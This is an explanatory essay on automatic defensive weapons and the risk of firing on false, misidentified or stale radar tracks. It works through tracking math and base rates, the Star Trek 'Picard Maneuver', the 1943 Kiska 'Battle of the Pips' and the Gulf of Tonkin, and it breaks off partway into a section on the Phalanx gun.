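# Automatic defensive weapons and the danger of firing on unverified information

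## How a defensive system turns a detection into a shot

An automatic defensive system is a weapon that protects a ship, base or area and that its crew can set to fire by itself on objects that meet preset criteria. Most are guns or missile batteries for shooting down missiles, rockets and aircraft. A radar detects an object, a computer estimates where it is heading and whether it is a danger, and the weapon fires, sometimes within seconds of the first radar echo. Armed forces have had such weapons since the Second World War. Their speed makes them useful but also dangerous, because there may be no time for anyone to check what the object is, and the weapon will fire on false or outdated information just as it would on good information.

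### Old weapons under a newer definition

In January 2023 the United States Department of Defense reissued its policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the policy's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", where "engage" means attack. The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which can fire without any further action from that person. The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says these supervised weapons can be used to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks that leave very little time to respond or that arrive in great numbers at once.

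This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a naval gun with a radar and a short list of rules can meet it. The Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that the definition depends on what the weapon does after someone activates it, and that this person may not know which target it will strike or when.

There is disagreement about whether such weapons belong in the debate about autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, regarded systems like the Phalanx naval gun as apparently under adequate human control, because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts disagree, arguing that decades of use have already reduced the operator to a supervisor who has very little to do and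 almost no time to act.

Air defences became automatic gradually. In the Battle of Britain, as Bode and Watts recount, radar reports went to headquarters staff, who filtered and plotted them by hand before passing them to the fighter squadrons. The United States Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the target's movement, but a gunner still followed the aircraft and fired. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies the Mark 56 as the first automatic air defence system. Bell Laboratories and an MIT laboratory invented it during the Second World War. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then left defenders less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and the Phalanx, which can fire by itself, entered American service at the end of the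 1970s.

SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of them had more than one type. That count is nine years old, but no newer worldwide count seems to have replaced it. The accompanying map also covers "semi-automatic" systems, so some of the 89 countries may own nothing that fires without approval. The survey does not cover how crews operate the systems. Bode and Watts still relied on the count in 2021, alongside an estimate of 2,000 close-in weapon systems in more than 45 states. These are the short-range guns and missiles that form the last line of defence of a ship or base.

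### From echo to shot

A defensive system works in seven steps: detect the object, form a track, identify it, judge the threat, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result. A single gun mount can carry out nearly all of them. In a larger network, radars, command posts and launchers many kilometres apart share the work.

The radar detects an object by sending out radio pulses and receiving their reflections. The delay gives the object's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. Waves, rain and birds also reflect the pulses, so designers set a threshold below which the receiver discards a return. A lower threshold lets through more false contacts, while a higher one delays the detection of a small missile.

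One echo gives an object's position at a single moment, which is too little to shoot at. The system needs a track, which is its running record of the object's estimated position, speed, course and identity. *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter* (Hew 2017), a study for the Australian defence department, distinguishes a track from a measurement, which is what a sensor read at one location and time. A track is an inference from many measurements that an object has, or will have, a certain property over some interval. To build one, the computer must assume that successive echoes came from the same object, and between echoes it moves the track along a predicted path. An object flying at 300 metres per second covers 3 km in ten seconds, so a position on a display is soon out of date unless new measurements keep arriving. Hew also notes that an action can take place some time after someone specifies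 it. The target keeps moving during that delay.

Units share tracks by data link, a radio network such as Link 16, which NATO forces use. A ship can therefore display, and in some cases fire on, an object that its own radar has never detected. The units must agree on each unit's position and on the time, because a ship can use a bearing and distance from another ship only if it knows where that ship was when it took the measurement.

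Radar shows how an object moves but seldom whose it is. To find out, many missile batteries and warships use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. SIPRI points out that in practice IFF can positively identify only friends. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft also fails to answer if its transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Operators add what other evidence they have, such as flight plans, altitude, radio calls and the aircraft's own radar emissions. Close-in weapons rarely carry IFF.

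Defensive systems identify threats mainly by trajectory and speed. The Phalanx fires only at objects that are heading for the ship at a speed within set limits. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, calculates where a rocket will land to determine whether it is worth intercepting. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to define zones where it may attack. A friendly aircraft returning to land also approaches the weapon, which will avoid firing on it only if the aircraft's speed, IFF reply or expected flight path distinguishes it from a missile.

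When several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them by preset parameters. A close-in gun generally fires at the most imminent threat first. The fire-control computer calculates where a shell or interceptor missile can meet the target, and the weapon fires. The radar then shows whether the object has vanished, broken up or kept coming. If it has kept coming, the system or its crew can fire again. If the track was wrong from the start, they may fire a second time based on the same error.

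### Who decides in each mode

The control mode settles which steps people perform. In outline, with many variations between actual weapons, the division looks like this:

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Radar and computer, with corrections by operators | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Operator, from IFF and other evidence | Computer proposes, operator can change the label | Computer, by preset rules |
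| Judge and rank threats | Operator | Computer ranks, operator reviews | Computer |
| Assign a weapon | Operator | Computer proposes | Computer |
| Fire | Operator gives the order | Operator approves | Computer, unless an operator stops it |
| Assess | Operator, from the radar picture | Computer reports, operator decides on another shot | Computer, under supervision |

Even in the last column, people have already activated the weapon, set the limits on speed and area, and loaded the flight data. SIPRI found that all air defence systems are meant to work under a commander who can stop them at any time.

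Much of the literature describes these arrangements by a person's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each shot, as in the manual and semi-automatic modes. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) includes a third position, off the loop, where people are absent from the process, and argues that the loop model suited simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful. The model still works tolerably well for one gun on one ship, but much less well where several crews and computers have each contributed to a track before one operator is asked to approve the shot.

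Bode and Watts use a five-level scale that runs from a person deliberating about a specific target to a program attacking with no human involvement. At one of the middle levels, the program selects a target and waits for a person's approval; at the next, it attacks unless a person vetoes the attack within a limited time. Bode and Watts classify both as "on the loop" because the operator monitors the system and reacts to targets the program has picked, though SIPRI would count required approval as "in the loop". Bode and Watts argue that the difference between the two levels can disappear in practice when the system runs at machine speed. An operator who has eight seconds to respond to a symbol marked hostile can press a button or leave it alone, but hardly has time to check whether the symbol is right.

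They add that the standard account of the operator's role assumes the person understands the situation well enough to judge it and knows enough about how the computer selects targets to question its choice. They conclude that operators do not always have this understanding or knowledge. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would further weaken the operator as a safeguard.

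Buyers and commanders also influence which mode a weapon uses. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, to run the complete sequence without an operator. According to SIPRI, prospective users feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company said that all its users in 2017 had set the gun so that an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its engineering. This is somewhat at odds with the American directive, which counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon system whichever mode the crew has selected.

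### The time available

Why would a commander give up the power to approve each shot? The best case for it is the anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the earth's surface curves away, so a low missile stays hidden until it is close. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can detect it is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√a + √m)

where d is in kilometres, and a and m are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. The constant comes from geometry. From a height h the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2Rh), and for R engineers take four thirds of the earth's true radius, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards.

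For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 30. Raising the antenna to 30 m adds only about 4 km, which the faster missile covers in under five seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. If the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must meet the attacker at least 5 km out, it has to leave the launcher within about 70 seconds of the slower missile's first appearance, or within 20 seconds for the faster one. Detection, tracking, identification and the choice of weapon all have to fit into that interval. If four fast missiles appear together and an operator handles them one after another, each gets five seconds. A gun with a range of 2 km leaves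 even less time, because the fast missile crosses that distance in little more than two seconds.

SIPRI reports that the Rapier, then Britain's main air defence missile, took six seconds from detection to launch, and that the Russian S-400 can track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. Armoured vehicles use active protection systems to shoot down incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles, and a delay of 300 milliseconds makes these systems useless against a typical missile launched from less than 400 m away. All 17 models in SIPRI's survey can detect a target, select it and fire without human involvement.

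The need for speed is real for sea-skimming missiles and rockets, but much weaker for something high and slow. By the same formula, an aircraft at 10,000 m comes into view of the antenna at 20 m when it is about 430 km away, if the radar is powerful enough. At 250 metres per second, it needs almost half an hour to reach the ship. It could launch a missile well before then, but the crew still has minutes to radio it and check its course. Practice seems to reflect this difference at least in part. SIPRI reports that the fully automatic mode of Aegis, the American navy's combat system for large warships, is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

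### Four ways the information can be wrong

The computer compares a track with its criteria and has no other information about the object. If a wrong track meets the criteria, the weapon can work exactly as designed and still hit something that nobody meant to attack. A track can be wrong in four ways. A false contact is a detection that corresponds to no real object of the kind reported, such as a stray echo mistaken for a ship. Misidentification gives a real object the wrong identity, such as labelling a friendly aircraft as a missile. Stale data were accurate when measured but no longer describe the target when the weapon fires. A reference error puts a real object in the wrong place because a clock has drifted or because two units have inconsistent data about their own positions.

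These errors can occur together, and a data link can pass any of them from one crew to another. If two ships display a track from the same radar, they may seem to confirm each other even though both displays rely on a single observation.

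## A fictional ship that fires where its target used to be

Stale data are easiest to study when little else goes wrong, as is nearly the case in "The Battle", a first-season episode of the American science-fiction series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that aired in November 1987. In it, starship captain Jean-Luc Picard tells his officers how he once beat an attacker by moving faster than the light that showed the attacker where he was.

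### The battle of Maxia

According to the fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia Memory Alpha, Picard's earlier ship, the Stargazer, was on a survey mission when it detected an unidentified vessel near a moon. The vessel ignored all calls, opened fire and scored two direct hits. Picard learned only nine years later that it belonged to the Ferengi, a species of traders.

With the Stargazer's shields nearly gone, Picard took a sensor bearing on the attacking Ferengi ship and ordered a burst of "warp", or faster-than-light travel. The burst lasted half a second, according to the synopsis in Reactor's *The Battle*, and the Stargazer stopped just off the attacker's bow. The Ferengi fired at the distant spot the Stargazer had just left, while Picard's ship fired everything it had and destroyed theirs. Starfleet, Picard's service, later put the tactic in its textbooks as the Picard Maneuver.

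In the dialogue Memory Alpha quotes, the officers say only that the Stargazer seemed to be "in two places at once" and that the attacker fired on the wrong one. Memory Alpha's article on the battle attributes this to the Ferengi sensors, which worked only at the speed of light.

### Ten seconds of old light

Light travels about 300,000 km per second, so an image from a distance d is d/c seconds old when it arrives, where c is the speed of light. *Picard Maneuver*, an article in STF Wiki, another fan encyclopedia, gives the starting distance as several million kilometres, which may be a fan's estimate. At 3 million km, the delay is 10 seconds.

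Suppose the Stargazer leaves at time zero and arrives beside the Ferengi half a second later. Light from its new position reaches them almost at once, but the last light from its old position doesn't arrive until 10 seconds, so the Ferengi see two ships for nine and a half seconds. In the episode the double image lasts only "an instant". If that means about one second, the Stargazer started from roughly 450,000 km away.

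The Ferengi's sensors had not malfunctioned, but the distant image showed where the Stargazer had been when the light left it, and the ship had moved by the time they fired. The same display also showed the ship in its new position, in a nearby image that was out of date by only a tiny fraction of a second. Presumably the Ferengi were already tracking and aiming at the distant image, and the nearby one looked like a ship that had just arrived.

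Discarding old tracks would not have helped the Ferengi computer if it measured a track's age from when light last arrived. Light from the Stargazer's old position kept arriving, so that track would have looked current until it vanished. The computer would have had to subtract the light's travel time to date each image by when the light left the ship. The nearer of two images of the same ship would then always be the more recent. Even so, as STF Wiki points out, the Ferengi would have had no time to use the answer, because the Stargazer opened fire as soon as it stopped.

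A Stack Exchange user asked how the trick could work when ships in the series detect things light years away and fight at warp speed. In Den of Geek's *Revisiting Star Trek TNG*, the reviewer objects that the special effect shows the ship travelling from one place to the other before the first image disappears. The reviewer is right, because with light-speed sensors, light from the end of the jump arrives before light from its beginning. An observer would see the Stargazer appear nearby and then a faint copy move backwards to the old position. Neither objection changes how the delay is calculated.

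### How far a target moves while the data age

Radar waves also travel at the speed of light, but over the distances of air defence their travel time hardly matters. An echo from an aircraft 300 km away takes a thousandth of a second to come back, and in that time an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 25 cm. Other delays matter more. A rotating antenna may point in a given direction only once every several seconds. Computers then need time to process the echo, a data link to pass the track on, a crew to decide, and the shell or missile to reach the target. Whether it hits depends on the total time from measurement to impact.

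If T is that total, v the target's speed and a the greatest acceleration it can manage, the target can be no farther from its last measured position than

error = v × T + ½ × a × T²

The speed term describes a target that simply keeps going. The acceleration term covers a change of speed or direction after the measurement. For an aircraft at 250 metres per second that can accelerate at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity, the figures are:

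| Age of the data | Distance flown at constant speed | Most that a manoeuvre can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 250 m | 15 m |
| 2 seconds | 500 m | 60 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.25 km | 375 m |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 km | 1.5 km |

Doubling the age of the data doubles the distance the target has flown but quadruples the effect of a manoeuvre on its position. A few seconds of extra delay can therefore matter a great deal against an agile target but little against a cargo ship, which covers 100 m in ten seconds at 10 metres per second.

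The two terms add up to a limit of 4 km after ten seconds, which an aircraft reaches only by accelerating straight ahead. If it turns at constant speed instead, it follows a circle with a radius of v²/a, or about 2.1 km. After ten seconds it is 2.35 km from where the radar last detected it, slightly less than if it had flown straight. It is also 1.44 km from where flying straight would have taken it, which is the distance that matters for a weapon that aims ahead of its target.

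Information about a target can become outdated even if the target has not moved. In 1943 American forces kept bombarding the Aleutian island of Kiska after its Japanese garrison had left, still believing that troops were there.

### Predicting ahead, and when to stop

Defensive systems use a tracking filter to predict how far the target has flown since the last echo. Between echoes, the filter advances the target's estimated position, in the simplest case by adding speed times elapsed time to the last position. When a new echo arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and corrects the estimated position and speed. The best-known version is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

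The filter also keeps a figure for how wrong its estimate might be. This figure has to grow between echoes, because the filter cannot know whether the target has turned. In one dimension, if the errors are independent, the uncertainty after T seconds is

σ(T) = √(σₚ² + (σᵥ × T)² + (½ × σₐ × T²)²)

Here σₚ is the uncertainty in the last estimated position, σᵥ the uncertainty in speed, and σₐ a typical size for accelerations that the filter has not observed. With illustrative values of 50 m, 10 m/s and 10 m/s², the position uncertainty is still about 51 m after one second. After ten seconds it is about 512 m, nearly all of it from possible manoeuvres.

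If the filter's uncertainty doesn't grow while the radar misses an aircraft, the filter can produce two tracks for one aircraft. A common rule assigns a new echo to an existing track if it lies within three standard deviations of the predicted position. Suppose the radar misses the turning aircraft for ten seconds and then detects it 1.44 km from the predicted position, with a measurement error of 50 m. With growing uncertainty, the filter accepts echoes up to about 1.5 km away, so it matches the echo to the aircraft's track and corrects it. With the uncertainty frozen at 50 m, it accepts only echoes within about 210 m. It would treat the echo as a second aircraft and start a new track, while the old track continued in a straight line with no aircraft there. The display would then show one aircraft in two places, much as the Ferengi saw the Stargazer, but because of poor software.

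Growing uncertainty also makes the filter more likely to confuse two aircraft. On the same figures, after 30 seconds without an echo the filter would accept any echo within about 13.5 km. In busy airspace, a different aircraft could easily be inside that circle. The filter might attach its echo to the old track, and the second aircraft would then carry whatever identity the crew had given the first, including "hostile".

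An old track should therefore expire. Designers commonly let a track "coast" on prediction alone for a limited time and delete it if the radar misses the target too many times in a row. The limit for firing can reasonably be stricter than the limit for display. If an interceptor's own radar can search 1 km to either side of the predicted point, the example track becomes too uncertain to shoot at after about eight seconds, although a crew might still want to see it. Deleting a track too soon is also risky, because a sea-skimming missile can fade among the waves for a few seconds while still approaching. The system must then build a new track with less time left to respond.

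The filter needs a correct clock for both prediction and expiry, because both depend on how much time has passed. In 1991 a drifting clock caused an American Patriot battery to look for an incoming missile in the wrong place.

None of this would have saved the Ferengi, because a filter allows only for motion its designer thought possible, and a jump of millions of kilometres in half a second lies far outside any sensible allowance. A real adversary can mislead a filter on a smaller scale by manoeuvring harder than it allows for or by feeding the radar false echoes. In a jamming technique called range-gate pull-off, an aircraft copies the radar's pulses and sends them back with a steadily increasing delay. The radar measures distance from the delay, so it can end up tracking a false echo that moves away from the real aircraft.

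### The gas between the ships

The manoeuvre had no known defence until the end of the episode. Bok, the father of the dead Ferengi commander, uses a mind-control device to make Picard relive the battle aboard the recovered Stargazer. Picard believes his current ship, the Enterprise, is the enemy and prepares to use the manoeuvre against it. His first officer, Riker, asks the android officer Data for a countermeasure.

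According to Memory Alpha, Data's solution relies on the traces of gas found even in deep space, which a ship compresses when it arrives nearby. The crew can find the Stargazer's real position by scanning for this compression close to the Enterprise. They then seize the Stargazer with a tractor beam, a device that holds objects at a distance, and this limits the directions in which it can fire. In STF Wiki's slightly different version, the disturbed gas indicates when the Stargazer has moved, so it serves more as an alarm that the old image is no longer valid.

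Checking the gas largely counts as using a second kind of evidence, because the ship's image and the compressed gas are separate physical effects that fail in different ways. Old light can show a ship in a place it has already left, but it cannot compress gas beside the Enterprise. The gas therefore settles which of the two images is current. A second look at the same light would not have done so, for the same reason that two displays fed by one radar do not confirm each other.

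The check has limits, because gas could show that something had arrived but could hardly show whose ship it was or what its captain intended. The Enterprise's crew already knew both, and they knew which trick to expect, so Data could prepare a test for it in advance. They also chose a response they could undo. If Data had been wrong, the tractor beam would have closed on empty space or briefly held a harmless ship. Firing a missile at a misjudged track cannot be undone in a comparable way.

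Earlier in the episode, Data also cross-checks a document. Bok has planted a false log in which Picard confesses to an unprovoked attack. In the forged text, as quoted by Memory Alpha, Picard supposes that he mistook the other ship's antenna for a cluster of weapons. According to Reactor, Data exposes the forgery by comparing the log with the ship's main computer record and finding that their checksums, totals computed from the stored data, do not match.

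### A crewed attacker

The Ferengi ship has obvious shortcomings as a model for automatic defence because it had a crew and was the attacker. According to the Stargazer's log, transcribed from the screen in Ex Astris Scientia's *Observations in TNG*, repeated attempts to warn the other craft off had failed. The story leaves open whether an officer or a computer chose the image to fire on. A gunner aiming by hand at the same image would also have missed, so the episode illustrates an error in the data and is not evidence about autonomy.

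Radar can keep updating a target's position while an operator decides whether to fire, so an eight-second delay does not make the position eight seconds old unless the order uses coordinates recorded at the start. This weakens the argument that automation solves the problem of stale positions by firing before the target has time to move. The operator's reason for firing can still go out of date during the delay. An aircraft that was heading for the ship may have turned away, and the operator will notice only by looking again before pressing the button.

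The Ferengi also fired into empty space and harmed only themselves. Near a real warship or air base, an airliner or a friendly aircraft may be in the place where a target used to be, or where a filter predicts it will be.

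## Battleships that fired at radar echoes near Kiska in 1943

In July 1943 an American naval force shelled a patch of sea near the Aleutian island of Kiska for half an hour, although no enemy ship was there. Unlike the Ferengi, who aimed at the old position of a real target, these gunners were shooting at false contacts. This became known as the Battle of the Pips, after the word for an echo on a radar screen. Officers mistook the echoes for ships and ordered the crews to shoot; none of the guns fired automatically.

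### Thirty-one minutes of gunfire

Japanese troops occupied Kiska and the neighbouring island of Attu in June 1942. By July 1943 the Americans had retaken Attu, and their navy was shelling Kiska ahead of an invasion. Cox (2018), in *The Aleutians Campaign, 1942–43*, a short account from the navy's history office, traces the battle to 23 July, when a Catalina patrol plane reported radar contact with seven ships 200 nautical miles southwest of Attu. American warships moved to intercept. The two destroyers guarding Kiska's harbour joined the pursuit, and the force that had just bombarded the island moved 80 miles away.

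Just after midnight on 26 July, the battleship Mississippi reported radar contacts 15 miles off. Radars on the battleship Idaho and the heavy cruisers Wichita and Portland picked them up too. Radars on the heavy cruiser San Francisco and all the destroyers detected nothing.

The battleships and cruisers opened fire at 00:13. At 00:44 Rear Admiral Robert Giffen ordered them to stop because the contacts had disappeared. By then the two battleships had fired 518 fourteen-inch shells and the three heavy cruisers had fired 487 eight-inch shells, or about one shell every two seconds in total. Cox's count of three cruisers seems to include San Francisco. If so, San Francisco was firing at something its own radar had never detected.

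Lookouts reported enemy star shells (illuminating rounds), torpedo wakes, lights and flares. Time's August 1952 article *Something in the Air* adds that radar operators called in corrections for what seemed to be near misses, and that nobody fired back. A search the next morning found nothing, "not even a dead whale", as the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison put it.

The accounts differ on some details. *Softening Up Kiska*, a chapter of a 1945 naval intelligence narrative, counts 485 8-inch shells instead of 487 and adds 101 smaller ones. It also discusses a contact held by the battleship New Mexico, which is missing from Cox's list of ships that detected something. Cox says the force was the one that had shelled Kiska on 22 July, and he places New Mexico in that force, so the identity of the second battleship is uncertain. According to *Time*, the firing lasted 45 minutes. Pacific Wrecks'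 *Battle of the Pips* puts the first contact 35 minutes after the ships opened fire, which cannot be right. It also explains that some histories give the date as 27 July because the ships were close to the International Date Line.

Some of what the crews reported probably had real causes. *Softening Up Kiska* mentions that the American ships used star shells themselves, and a lookout who expected a Japanese fleet could easily have mistaken a distant flare for a Japanese one. The near misses may have a similar explanation. A heavy shell throws up a column of water that reflects radar, so an operator would have seen real echoes from the splashes around a false echo that looked like a ship. Correcting the aim from one salvo to the next would have felt like fighting a real opponent. When the contacts vanished under fire, they looked as sinking ships would have.

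### A mountain that kept pace with the fleet

Radar officers later suggested that the contacts were echoes from Amchitka, an island about 110 nautical miles away. *Softening Up Kiska* calls them "triple-trip" echoes. A radar restarts its timing with each new pulse, so the distance it displays is reliable only if the echo returns before the next pulse leaves. The greatest distance at which this happens is the unambiguous range:

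R = c / (2 × n)

where c is the speed of light and n the number of pulses per second. The 2 is there because the pulse has to travel out and back. An echo from beyond R arrives after the next pulse has left, and the radar displays the object too close by exactly R. If two more pulses have left, the object appears too close by 2R.

The chapter gives New Mexico's true distance to Amchitka as 223,000 yards and the displayed distance as about 23,000. The difference of 200,000 yards is 2R, so R is 100,000 yards, or 91 km. By the formula, such a radar sends about 1,640 pulses per second, or one every 0.61 milliseconds. A pulse takes 1.36 milliseconds to reach Amchitka and return, and the radar sends two more pulses before the echo arrives. The echo comes 0.14 milliseconds after the second of these, the same delay as an echo of that pulse from a ship 21 km away.

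Amchitka would normally have been below the radar horizon. By the formula given earlier, an antenna 30 m above the sea can detect a hill 400 m high from no more than about 105 km, and the island was about 204 km away. The explanation therefore depends on unusual weather. Giffen told Time that the navy was by then convinced that the pulses had bounced off a layer of warm air above the ships to Amchitka's mountains and back. Engineers would now say that such a layer bends the waves back towards the surface. The same effect had occurred three years before the Kiska firing, when radar on the carrier Yorktown, 450 miles off southern California, picked up puzzling echoes that turned out to come from the coast around San Diego.

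New Mexico's contact appeared to move roughly parallel to the American ships and slightly slower, although a mountain is stationary. The triple-trip explanation accounts for this well. Suppose a mountain 110 miles away is directly to one side of a ship, and the ship sails one nautical mile. The mountain's bearing changes by only about half a degree. The plotting team, however, marks the contact at a little over 11 miles, where half a degree is about a tenth of a mile. The contact therefore falls back a tenth of a mile relative to the ship, so on the chart it has moved forward nine tenths of a mile. If the ship were doing 15 knots, the mountain would look like a vessel on a parallel course at about 13.5 knots.

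That match is the best evidence that the echoes came from the mountain, but it is not proof. The officers worked it out afterwards by assuming the atmosphere was unusual that night, and the chapter says only that the contacts might have arisen this way. Morison also blamed echoes from mountains. Others have proposed rafts of petrels, seabirds that migrate through the Aleutians every July. Birds would explain why the search found no wreckage, but a flock would have been where the radar showed it, so San Francisco's radar would have had a fair chance of detecting it too. The flock would also have had to keep up with the fleet. The bird theory is conjecture, and Pacific Wrecks still lists the cause as unknown.

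The triple-trip theory could also explain why the ships disagreed, if their radars sent pulses at different rates. Lowering the rate from 1,640 pulses per second to 1,600 would move the false echo from about 21 km to about 16.5 km, while a real ship at 21 km would still appear at 21 km. Later radars test for false echoes by varying the interval between pulses, and reject echoes that jump.

### How often an alarm is right

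How strongly radar contacts on four ships confirm an enemy's presence depends on how often such contacts are false, how common real enemies are in the area, and whether all four radars could be wrong for the same reason. In 1943, the four ships' contacts must have seemed like strong confirmation.

Take an imaginary detector that raises an alarm for 99% of hostile objects and for 1% of harmless ones. It sounds as if its alarms should be right 99% of the time, but that does not follow. If h is the share of objects that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

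P = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and h is called the base rate. For 100,000 objects, the results are:

| Share of objects that are hostile | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 5 | 19,800 | 800 | 96% |

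The detector is the same in every row. At 1 in 1,000, it produces ten false alarms for every true one because there are so many harmless objects it can misidentify.

An officer who expects an attack is in effect using one of the lower rows. That is reasonable if the expectation rests on good information, since a contact is more credible on a night when the enemy is known to be coming than in peacetime. But if the officer believes that 1 object in 5 is hostile when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the officer will be 96% confident in alarms that are right 9% of the time. Looking at the radar screen won't reveal the mistake, because it is in what the officer already believed.

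Giffen's force had reasons to expect a fight. The Catalina had reported seven ships, and a Japanese convoy under Rear Admiral Kimura had left the Kuril Islands for Kiska on 22 July. It is uncertain whether the Catalina had found that convoy. Either way, the Americans were right to expect Japanese ships in the area that week, but wrong to think that the ships were at that bearing at that hour.

It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the Catalina's report makes the pips believable, the pips cannot then count at full weight as evidence for the report. The lookouts' sightings were hardly independent either, because the men had been told that an enemy fleet was out there and could hear their own guns firing.

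A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a second alarm then raises the chance of a real enemy from 9% to about 91%. If both detectors pick up the same mountain through the same layer of air, the chance stays near 9% however many ships report a contact. The ships off Kiska had separate radars, not just separate displays fed by one radar, but a single cause could still have misled several of them.

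San Francisco's blank screen was also evidence, but its weight depends on how good the radar was. Suppose 1 object in 5 is hostile and one detector has raised an alarm, bringing the chance of a real enemy to 96%. If a second, independent detector of the same quality raises no alarm, the chance drops back to 20%. If the second detector misses 30% of real targets, the chance drops only to 88%. Early naval radars often missed things, so the officers may have had some excuse for trusting the ships that had a contact over those without one.

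The false alarm rate isn't fixed either. It is an average over many conditions, and a layer of warm air can push it far above that average for a night. If it rose from 1% to 50%, an alarm in the 1-in-5 case would be right only about a third of the time. Time's article gives an example from 1952, when jet fighters went up to look for unidentified blips over Washington. Two of the pilots found radar targets, but it later appeared that they had been aiming at each other.

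### The landing on an empty island

Kimura reached Kiska two days after the battle. He had turned back from an earlier attempt in mid-July when his ships ran low on fuel while waiting for fog thick enough to hide them. This time the fog held, and the two destroyers that normally watched the harbour had left to chase the reported convoy. According to Cox, Kimura took all 5,183 men aboard in under an hour on 28 July and brought them safely back to the Kurils. The next morning a Catalina reported seven ships on radar northwest of Attu. If those were Kimura's ships, the report came too late to stop the evacuation.

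The Americans did not know that the garrison had gone. The narrative held by the Navy Department Library lists naval bombardments of the island on 2 and 12 August, and Cox describes two weeks of attacks by battleships and heavy bombers. Some pilots, who like the lookouts in July expected to find the enemy, even reported anti-aircraft fire, although nobody was left to man the guns.

On 15 August an invasion force of 34,000 Americans and Canadians began to land. They met no opposition, but in the fog they shot at one another, and Cox puts the number of Americans killed this way at 17. The first row of the table covers this case. There were no Japanese soldiers on the island, so anyone a soldier took for one was a comrade, however well he saw or aimed. Three nights later the destroyer Abner Read, which was supporting the landing, lost its stern to what the navy later believed was a drifting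 mine, and 71 of its crew were killed or missing.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

Doubtful contacts had much larger consequences in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats did attack the American destroyer Maddox. Two nights later, in the dark and in bad weather, Maddox and a second destroyer, Turner Joy, reported radar contacts and torpedoes in the water, and manoeuvred and fired for several hours. The earlier attack had given the crews good reason to expect another.

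Soon after the firing ended, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. He said that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might account for them, and that his superiors should evaluate the evidence completely before doing anything more. In a later message, however, he said he was certain that the original ambush had been genuine. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation on television late that evening, Washington time, roughly ten hours after Herrick's warning, and carrier aircraft bombed North Vietnamese bases on 5 August.

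Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study declassified in 2005 that no attack took place on 4 August. The North Vietnamese navy had spent that night trying to salvage boats damaged in the first clash. Officials in Washington had relied heavily on messages intercepted by the agency that seemed to confirm the destroyers' reports. Hanyok found that the agency had misread some of these messages and had not given officials most of the relevant intercepts. The analysts who selected and translated the messages already believed that an attack had taken place, so the intercepts were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Johnson used as his authority to wage war in Vietnam.

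## The Phalanx gun: a ship's defence that can fire by itself

Officers off Kiska and in the Gulf of Tonkin misread doubtful contacts and gave orders to fire. The Phalanx, a close-in naval gun, can fire without an order once its crew has switched it to automatic. The American navy installed the first production guns in 1980, and by 2007, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, 22 navies had received about 900. Phalanx guns have hit at least two friendly warships and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1987 one did not fire when two missiles struck its ship.

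### From the first echo to the last round

A Phalanx carries two radars on the same mount as the gun. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it updates each contact every two thirds of a second. The tracking radar covers a much smaller patch of sky but measures it far more precisely. In Robert Stoner's technical account for NavWeaps, the search radar picks up a missile at about 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar locks on at 5 and the gun opens fire at about 2. Other descriptions put the start of firing at 1 mile, and the distances differ between versions. On Stoner's figures, a missile flying straight at the ship leaves this much time:

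| Event | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar starts a track | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
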